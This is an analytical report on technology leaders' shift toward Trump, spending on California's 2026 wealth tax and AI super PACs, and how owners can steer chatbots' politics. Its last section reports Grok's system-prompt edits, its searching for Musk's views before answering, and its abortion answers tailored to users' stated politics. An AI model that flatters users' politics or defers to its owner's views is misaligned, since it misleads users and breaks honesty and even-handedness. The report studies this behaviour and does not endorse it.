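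In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argues that technology and markets are the source of nearly all material progress, and that slowing down AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Its list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should check an innovation for harm before they adopt it. Its "patron saints" include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian artist who supported Mussolini, and Nick Land, a philosopher who rejects democracy. The manifesto does not endorse a party, and states that its supporters can be on the left or the right. It is useful evidence of Andreessen's opinions about regulation nine months before he endorsed Trump, but it does not show where he got them.

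*The Technological Republic*, by Alex Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, contradicts Thiel's essay on the role of government. The book argues that Silicon Valley owes its success to the American state and has wasted its talent on shopping and advertising, and that engineers should help defend the country instead. A Democrat who favoured a strong military could agree with most of it. The book appeared in February 2025, so it cannot have caused anyone to support Trump in the 2024 election.

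Writers on the right give a friendlier version of the same explanation. Another essay in City Journal draws on Thiel's idea of "definite optimism", the belief that the future improves only if people make concrete plans and carry them out. It argues that technologists joined the right because Republicans had become more tolerant of risk and more appreciative of people who build things. It predicts that the idea will appeal most to makers of physical products, such as rockets and weapons, because regulation slows them more than it slows software companies. Musk and Palmer Luckey fit this prediction well, but Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks fit it less well because they made their names in software.

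None of these writers shows that a text changed anyone's vote. On their podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz talked about taxes, AI rules and cryptocurrency. Texts from 2007 and 2009 also cannot explain why so many people declared their support for Trump in the summer of 2024, or why Thiel, who had known Yarvin for years, did less for Trump that year than in 2016. González himself concludes that opportunism and fear moved most of the industry's leaders.

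### Access and fear

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* makes the fullest case that power explains the shift, although its author is very hostile to the investors. It quotes parts of the July 2024 podcast that received less attention. The two men complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that the head of the SEC had turned down at least six requests for a meeting. They then described a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club and said that Trump's daughter and grandchildren had visited Horowitz's house.

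The article also quotes an interview with Jason Calacanis, an investor who knows many of Trump's supporters in the industry. The interviewer asked why business leaders were so upset with Biden, who had not raised their taxes. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," Calacanis replied. Stressing that he was describing other people's views, he said businesspeople would accept tariffs and give humiliating gifts in exchange for access that let them influence policy.

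But Andreessen and Horowitz did meet Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, and what they heard was part of what upset them. Access is also hard to separate from policy, because an investor who wants the SEC to change its policy has to persuade someone in the government.

Musk had a stronger complaint about access. He visited the White House once in Biden's first three years, in September 2023, and met staff but not the president, according to Fortune (2024). He had gone several times under Obama and Trump. The Biden administration had also left Tesla out of a 2021 White House event for electric carmakers.

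Others had reason to be afraid, as Anthropic's quarrel with the administration showed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's chief executive had compared Trump to a feudal warlord. Sacks denied a report that his criticism of the company had led to federal scrutiny, and pointed out that the White House had approved its product for government use. Four months later, Trump ordered the government to stop using it.

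### Testing the explanations

Endorsement dates are an imperfect guide to when people changed their minds. City Journal describes an "availability cascade", in which each person who declares for Trump makes it easier for the next to do so. If so, some leaders may have changed their minds years before they said so. Smith recalled that founders had told him as early as 2022 that the industry was moving towards Trump.

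Musk's break with the Democrats in May 2022 counts against the power explanation, because they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress at the time. Policy explains it only in part, since the AI order and the main dispute over cryptocurrency came later. Culture is a better explanation, because Musk said when he announced his decision that the Democrats had become the party of "division & hate", and he was about to buy Twitter, largely because he objected to its rules on speech.

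The policy explanation fits the endorsements of June and July 2024 reasonably well, because an election forces people to choose and a second Biden term would have continued policies that the investors disliked. The power explanation also fits, except for the earliest endorsements, such as Sacks's, which came before Trump was the clear favourite.

The power explanation fits the leaders who became friendly to Trump only after he had won, such as Zuckerberg and Bezos, much better than the other explanations do. Biden's policies had been hurting Meta and Amazon for years, yet neither man endorsed Trump when it could have helped him win.

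Policy alone does not easily explain why some technology entrepreneurs stayed with the Democrats. Reid Hoffman disliked Khan's antitrust policy and was rich enough to face the proposed tax, but he supported Harris. So did the investor Mark Cuban, who had warned publicly that Biden's hostility to cryptocurrency would cost him support. Both had also lived through the same pandemic and arguments about diversity as those who moved right. The policies may have been necessary for the shift, but something else must explain why Andreessen moved and Hoffman did not, possibly the size of their cryptocurrency investments or how much they disliked Trump.

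The Trump administration's actions in the summer of 2026 were an unusually direct test of the policy explanation. The administration made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of its most advanced models and had OpenAI limit the release of another, according to Techdirt. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the government before a release (Smillie, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz had feared this type of control under Biden. Techdirt found no public sign that they regretted backing Trump, and they went on to give heavily to Republicans in the midterms.

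This casts serious doubt on their stated reasons but does not rule them out, because the two investors could have disliked what Trump was doing and still preferred him. The controls applied to a few large companies, not to the start-ups they invest in. Trump had also given them much of what they wanted on cryptocurrency, and Democrats were promising even more regulation of AI.

After the midterms, technology leaders' policy interests and the balance of power favoured different parties. Digital Journal's *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026) reported that Democrats had campaigned against data centres and the AI industry, and that the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. Several companies moved towards the Democrats, although leaders who cared mainly about regulation should have moved closer to the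 Republicans. 김 reports that large technology companies had given more than $600 million to Republican campaign groups, and that AI companies then signalled they were willing to accept regulation and promised money for local schools and power grids. Karp, who had donated to Trump's White House ballroom, now said that Trump's immigration enforcement "kinda went too far", according to Hilden.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, industry leaders joined Trump at the White House five weeks before the midterms even though polls showed growing opposition to him. This fits the power explanation badly, because leaders who simply followed power might have kept their distance. The article suggests that the pleasure of presidential access blinded them. They may also have reasoned that Trump would run the executive branch until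 2029 whoever controlled Congress. David Graham of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, thinks they had mistaken the 2024 election for a lasting change in American politics. If he is right, they were following power but had misjudged how it would shift.

Different explanations seem to fit different people. Policy, especially on cryptocurrency, best explains the investors who endorsed Trump in 2024 and have not publicly broken with him. The wish to stay on good terms with whoever holds power best explains the heads of large companies, who became friendly to Trump after he won and began to hire Democrats when his party lost. Culture helps explain Musk's shift. The evidence that ideas caused the shift is weakest, although they gave some converts a way to describe what they already wanted.

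### Did their views change, or did the parties?

The simplest explanation is that technology leaders have always disliked regulation, and they moved toward Republicans because Democrats regulated the industry lightly under Obama but much more heavily under Biden.

Malhotra made a version of this argument in his 2023 essay weighing "voice" against "exit". Under Obama, he argued, the industry used its voice within the Democratic Party, and people moved freely between its companies and the administration. Democrats saw technology as a "clean" industry, unlike oil, and could accept its donations without embarrassment. After 2016 they began to associate it with misinformation and foreign interference in elections. Malhotra thought the industry might lose influence because it now fitted neither party. But a few leaders gained influence, including Musk and Sacks, who had posts in a Republican administration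 within 15 months of his essay.

Even if Malhotra's untested conjecture about newer cultural issues is right, industry elites may not have changed their minds. Nobody asked founders about vaccine mandates in 2017, and some may have applied values they already held, such as a dislike of conformity, to new questions like this one and reached conservative answers.

The 2017 scores can help estimate how much of the shift to the right a changing party could explain if founders' views stayed the same. This estimate assumes a founder with the average founder's views and uses the two groups of donors to represent the parties.

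| Distance from the average founder | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Social issues | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Globalisation | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Regulation | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Democrats are closer to her by a total of 0.89 on the first three areas, and Republicans are closer by 0.24 on regulation. If she cares equally about the first three, she will prefer the Republicans only when she cares at least 3.7 times as much about regulation as about each of the others (0.89 ÷ 0.24). If Democrats become stricter on regulation and their score rises from 0.69 to 0.80, the Republican advantage on regulation grows to 0.35 and the threshold falls to 2.5.

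The four scales are not strictly comparable, so these numbers only illustrate how a party could move a long way on regulation and lose just the people who already cared about it far more than anything else. An investor whose fortune depends on cryptocurrency rules and mergers could easily be one of them, but a typical founder probably would not. This explanation does not require anyone to have changed their mind, and it fits what happened in 2024 better than the idea that the industry as a whole moved right.

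The parties' positions on regulation do not explain every leader's shift. Some leaders' behaviour changed between the week before the 2024 election and the week after it, and in the first week of November 2026, although neither party's position on regulation changed in either period.

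## Spending on a wealth tax and on AI regulation in 2026

Spending for or against a single policy is easier to interpret than a donation to a political party, which supports everything the party does. An investor who gives $1 million to a Republican committee may want lower taxes, fewer immigrants or approval for a merger, and the donation record looks the same in every case. Someone who pays for advertisements against a tax wants that tax to fail, whatever she thinks of the party that supports it.

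Donors can disagree sharply with the candidates they fund. According to the tracker in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, AI companies and their executives gave $97,367 to Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. In 2026 Khanna campaigned for a tax on billionaires' wealth while some of the richest people in technology paid to defeat it. AI donors also gave almost the same amount to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson ($108,887), as to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries ($104,300). These gifts look more like attempts to gain access than signs of agreement with either man.

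In 2026, spending on single policies offered a test of both parts of the 2017 finding that technology founders favour redistribution and oppose regulation. California voted on the wealth tax, and rival groups of AI donors fought over the rules for their own industry. Such spending still reflects self-interest as well as belief, and it doesn't show the views of people who gave no money.

### The terms of Proposition 40

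Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on people worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. It would have covered most of their wealth, including company shares (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed it to make up for federal cuts to health care under Trump. Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care and the rest to education and food assistance. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to raise tens of billions of dollars, and *Silicon Valley billionaires shell out to defeat Proposition 40* (Cooke, 2026) gave an upper figure of $100 billion over five years.

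Suppose a founder's entire $10 billion fortune is a 20 percent stake in a $50 billion company, and she paid almost nothing for the shares. Her wealth tax bill would be $500 million. If she sold shares to pay it, she would also owe tax of about 37 percent on the gain (23.8 percent federal and 13.3 percent state).

| | |
|---|---|
| Wealth tax at 5 percent | $500 million |
| Shares she must sell to have that much left after tax ($500 million ÷ 0.629) | $795 million |
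| Capital gains tax on the sale | $295 million |
| Her stake in the company afterwards | 18.4% |

She would have owed the $295 million anyway if she had sold those shares later. But many founders avoid selling, because they can borrow against their shares while they live, and their heirs pay no income tax on gains made before they inherited the shares.

The income taxes in the 2017 survey would cost her far less. If her salary is $2 million, an extra 5 percentage points of tax on income above $1 million comes to $50,000 a year. The wealth tax would cost 10,000 times as much. A founder worth $2 million, who is closer to the typical respondent, would owe nothing under Proposition 40.

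### Who paid, who left and who accepted the tax

Opponents of the wealth tax contributed $378.4 million to defeat it and pass related measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million, according to *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026). Some of the opponents made their money in finance, so the $378.4 million overstates what technology leaders spent. Google co-founder Sergey Brin set up the main opposition committee, Building a Better California, in January 2026 and gave it about $102 million. *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort* (Poston, 2026) reported that the fight over the tax accounted for nearly half of all spending on the state's November ballot measures.

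By October 20 the committee had spent about $118.5 million opposing the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, and even more, $186 million, supporting two other measures, according to Hong (2026), in *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure*. Proposition 41 would stop the state from exempting new taxes from its spending limit, which would make the revenue from a billionaire tax harder to use. Proposition 42 would ban new taxes on financial assets and limit retroactive ones. If either measure won more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, it could stop the tax even if a majority of voters approved the tax.

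Brin and his fellow Google co-founder, Larry Page, began cutting ties with California in anticipation of the tax, as ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reported. The residency date gave billionaires a reason to leave before the end of 2025, because leaving later would not have exempted them from this tax, although it might have protected them from another one.

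Mark Zuckerberg said that he would stay in the state for eight years. He reached an agreement with Meta that would help him pay the tax while keeping his share of the company, which would avoid the loss of control that founders fear from selling shares. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. Both men accepted that they might have to pay, but this did not necessarily mean that they supported the measure.

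Brin's $102 million gift was small compared with the tax he might have owed. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $231 billion shortly before the vote, so the tax could have cost him more than $11 billion. Self-interest alone would justify the gift if he expected it to make the tax's defeat just one percentage point more likely. Wright and Duffy (2026) similarly suggested in *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax* that the money could become one of his best investments. But if the state accepted that he had moved out before January 1, he would have owed nothing, and his spending would need another explanation, such as fear of later taxes or a sincere objection to the policy.

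Voters rejected Proposition 40, with about 52 percent opposed, and narrowly approved Proposition 42. State legislators cannot override the new ban, so only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union and its allies have talked about trying again in 2028.

The result does not show how much the money mattered. The California Democratic Party supported the tax, but Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association opposed it. In a poll, voters with household incomes below $100,000 split about evenly, while roughly 6 in 10 with higher incomes opposed the tax. Because the vote was close, Newsom's opposition may have been decisive, and opponents could have won even with less money.

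### Does the campaign contradict the 2017 survey?

People who suspected that the founders' support for redistribution in 2017 was just talk can point to this campaign. Some of the richest founders spent heavily to stop Proposition 40, which proposed a large tax on their shares, and they backed Proposition 42, a ban on future taxes of the same kind. A donor who objected only to the details of Proposition 40 had no need for a lasting ban. But the ban is weaker evidence than it seems, because Proposition 42 was also a way to defeat Proposition 40, and some donors may have funded it only for that reason.

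The alternative reading is that the survey and the campaign involved different people and different taxes. The 2017 respondents were mostly millionaires, and the researchers asked them about income taxes. At least 30 billionaires supplied more than $293 million of the money in the Proposition 40 fight, according to a Politico analysis that Hong cites. Without a newer survey, it is unknown how founders who would have owed nothing felt about the tax. *California billionaire tax brawl kicks into high gear* (Pho, 2026) reported a wave of online opposition from entrepreneurs as well as moguls in August, which suggests that some non-billionaires also disliked the tax, although people who post about a tax may be very different from those who do not.

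Someone can also consistently favour redistribution and oppose this particular tax. Newsom argued that a state wealth tax would drive rich people and their businesses out of California, and said he would support a national tax on billionaires instead. His worry is reasonable because California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. However, the hypothetical founder would still owe the $500 million if she left after the residency date, and that would equal 25 years of her state income tax if she normally paid $20 million a year. The state would therefore lose most from billionaires who had already left, and from those the vote persuaded to leave or never to come.

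On the same day, Californians extended higher income tax rates on people who earn more than $371,000. Voters in Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. ABC News reported that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny compared with spending in the fight over California's wealth tax. This fits the view that technology's richest people object much less to income taxes than to wealth taxes. It is also consistent with self-interest, since an income tax barely affects a fortune held in unsold shares.

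The second reading is more convincing for ordinary founders, because a campaign by a few dozen billionaires is almost no evidence about people worth $2 million. The campaign is better evidence about the billionaires than the survey, which included few or none of them. Many were willing to spend large sums to protect their shares from a tax. That does not show that they had changed their minds about redistribution, because nobody asked them about a tax on shares in 2017.

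### The AI policies that technology leaders sought from Trump

Technology leaders got some of the AI policies they wanted without spending on the midterms. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on the day he took office. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, and in July he ordered faster permits for data centres. That December he allowed Nvidia to sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had lobbied for looser export limits, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for tighter ones.

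Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the AI industry began spending heavily on Trump after the 2024 election and received clear "returns" in influence over policy. The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI does not fit that timing, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, months before anyone donated to the inauguration. Donations and access more plausibly explain the decision to allow chip exports to China, since many Republicans wanted to keep advanced chips out of the country and Trump changed his own position.

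The industry pursued federal pre-emption, a law that would override state AI rules, longer than any other policy. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the administration for some form of it, arguing that different rules in 50 states would slow American companies in their competition with China. Critics replied that Congress had passed no comparable rules, so overriding the states would leave many uses of AI with little regulation.

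| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year limit on state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill | The House approved it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Pre-emption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it |
| 2026 | A national AI law | Leading the Future, a super PAC network, was still campaigning for one in November |

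Trump's order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress. In 2026 Trump continued to press for a federal framework that would override "cumbersome" state laws, while AI super PACs put money into state races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

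The populist right did much to block federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the limit on state laws, and would have opposed the bill if she had known. Senator Josh Hawley objected that states would lose the power to protect children and workers, and Steve Bannon saw the limit as a gift to technology companies. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to remove it. Some of the governors were not populists and mainly wanted to keep their states' powers, so populists were not solely responsible for the near-unanimous Senate vote to remove the limit.

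Republican resistance continued in the states. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more transparent. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

### The AI super PACs and their donors

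Leading the Future began in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It supports light regulation of AI and a national law that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

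Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic promised $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state rules without adequate federal rules in place (NPR, carried by WYSU, 2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction kept Anthropic's money from going directly to Public First's candidates, but the gift could still have helped them by freeing the network's other donors to pay for election advertising.

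Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to them. In the primaries that March, the committees supported Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois. State legislators write most American AI rules, so focusing on state races makes sense for a company that wants to limit those rules.

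Both national networks have one arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois Democratic primaries, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs ran advertisements about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies, and that these advertisements seldom mentioned AI or cryptocurrency. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, but in 2026 their money helped fund a network that also helped elect his opponents.

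This makes their gifts to Leading the Future much better evidence of their views on AI policy than of their party preference. It also qualifies the earlier comparison of party donations, because The New York Times classed the Brockmans as Republican donors even though half of the $50 million they gave in federal elections went to this network.

Leading the Future fits the 2017 finding that founders oppose regulation, but Public First seems to contradict it. White told NPR that their rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Each network's policy could also help its donors' businesses. Start-up investors gain when young companies have fewer rules to follow, while Anthropic can afford to comply with safety rules and markets itself partly on its caution. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of supporting regulation for its own benefit. Yet the company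 lost government business rather than allow some military uses of its models, so it does not always choose the most profitable policy.

The contradiction with the survey is smaller than it appears. Founders in 2017 objected mainly to labour rules, and more of them wanted to increase regulation of new technology than to reduce it. An executive who wanted weak unions and safety tests for AI would not have been unusual among them. But the AI networks' largest donors are too few, and too deeply involved in AI, for their donations to show what the typical founder thinks about such tests.

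### What the AI money achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker, which Sataua cites. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and prominent leaders to the industry's super PACs and non-profits by late September. The second total is larger partly because the groups can also spend on state races, salaries and issue advertising, or save the money.

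Some of the spending is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them, so Bores was an obvious target. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

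Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future gained little on policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he rejected both Anthropic and OpenAI and promised to regulate them anyway (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The campaign against Bores may still deter other legislators from writing AI bills, since few could count on $15 million from the other side. Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

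After that, the networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on Bores. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

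These are four of the competitive races in which they did spend money.

| Race | Candidate and backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), two super PACs linked to Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R), Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R), Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
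| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D), Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R), Public First | $274,000 | Won |

About 92 percent of the money in the table backed candidates who lost. Republicans did badly across the country, so most of these candidates might have lost even without the industry's support. In South Carolina, however, the money probably did Graham some harm. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used it to call her "Data Center Darline", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

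A count of wins would make the industry look much more successful. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and most of its later spending went to safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains how such records mislead, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled its strategy. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates.

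Supporting safe candidates may be useful, because a member of Congress who was always going to win may still feel grateful. But super PACs also gain influence when legislators fear that opposing an industry could cost them their seats. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but Ohio's voters elected him. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

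## Whether owners' politics shows up in AI models and platforms

The leaders of AI companies gained little from the money they spent on the 2026 elections, but some also control products that answer political questions. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users of their assistants. Either company can change what its assistant says about taxes or abortion without a new law or an election. A leader's donations do not show whether he has interfered with a model's answers, because he may leave the model alone, and a model can lean left or right for reasons unrelated to him.

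### From an owner's view to a model's answer

Political choices can enter a model at several stages. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the main ones.

1. The model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which the company chooses.
2. It learns to follow instructions from thousands of questions paired with good answers.
3. People rank several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred.
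4. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and sometimes filters that block certain questions or answers.

After that, someone has to decide to release the model.

The second and third stages require a view of what makes a good answer to a political question. Some companies set out that view in a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The people who rank answers apply both the company's rules and their own judgement.

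The easiest way for an owner to change a model's answers is to edit the system prompt. One employee can add a sentence in minutes, and it affects every conversation from then on. Changing the rankings used in training takes much longer and involves many engineers and contractors, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which stage produced a model's behaviour.

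The five main American companies differ in who has the final say over all this.

| Company | Who has the final say | What it publishes about its model's intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | Grok's system prompts |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 60 percent of the votes | No comparable document |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes | Short guidelines for the Gemini app |
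| OpenAI | A board that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Model Spec |
| Anthropic | A board; a trust whose members own no shares can choose the majority | The constitution |

Musk and Zuckerberg can overrule anyone in their companies, and other shareholders cannot remove them. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have boards that could dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after almost all of the staff threatened to leave. Employees can therefore be a stronger check than directors. Directors are also unlikely to notice one changed sentence in a system prompt.

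### How xAI changed Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In May, another employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the passage.

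Neither case proves that Musk gave an order. If xAI's explanations are true, two employees each changed the political instructions of a widely used model on their own, in a direction their employer might be expected to like.

Musk's part in the changes that summer is much clearer. In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence more deadly than left-wing violence. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to be willing to give politically incorrect answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within days, Grok was also praising Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

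The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, mostly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

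The reporters also tested a version for businesses that lacked the public system prompt. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so xAI's instructions, and not just its training data, probably produced the rightward answers. The leftward shift on social issues is harder to attribute to Musk, and it suggests that a few sentences of instruction can push a model in a general direction without giving the writer control over each answer.

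That month, Grok 4 also sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. The independent researcher Simon Willison called this "extraordinary" in an Associated Press story that he quotes on his blog (Willison, in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). An AFP report carried by Space Daily describes Grok's response to a question about the New York mayoral election. Grok found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the race, then said that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with Musk's vision. In AFP's own tests, Grok looked up Musk's views on only some questions and in most cases did not cite him.

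xAI said that nobody had told Grok to do this. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company explained that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. If that explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner simply because it has learned who the owner is.

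Other tests from 2025 place Grok at very different points on the political spectrum. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the testing-tool developer Promptfoo, found it to the right of most models but still left of centre, and harsher on Musk's companies than any other model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz.

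According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged Grok the most left-wing. Assessments of Grok's politics may differ partly because researchers often use the interface for software developers, where xAI's public system prompt may not apply.

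### Grok's political answers in 2026

Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports that in March 2026 Musk promoted a new version of Grok as "BASED", slang for unafraid of liberal opinion, and that he and other users posted comparisons with rival chatbots. Timoneda had already saved several hundred conversations with Grok 3, and repeated them in July with Grok 4.3. In each, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the main study, two other AI models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), but only one of them scored the comparison between versions.

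Grok 3 usually declined to answer the question. When it did answer, its answers were probably what users wanted to hear, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers were still adapted to conservatives, averaging 0.83 for the strongest of them, but its answers to strong liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. This change almost disappears if refusals count as 5, because the two versions then average 5.10 and 4.72. To see it, one has to look separately at which users get answers and what those answers are.

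Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 also dates from early 2025, so the comparison covers several rounds of training rather than just one update.

A measure of even-handedness gives a similar result. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on whether they treat matching left-wing and right-wing requests with the same helpfulness and tone. Grok's score fell from 67.5 percent for version 4.1 Fast to 60.1 for 4.2 and 48.4 for 4.3. But the score for OpenAI's models also fell, from 64.7 percent for GPT-5 to 43.0 for GPT-5.2, and nobody has proposed a political reason for that. Swings of this size may be a normal side effect of retraining.

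Grok also differs from other models on politics outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what six models wrote about 107 proposals from the Swedish election campaign. The positions of Claude and Gemini correlated with those of the other models at about 0.82 on average, and Grok's at only 0.63. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly favoured the left (News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)).

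The widest gap appeared just before the midterm elections. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
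| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
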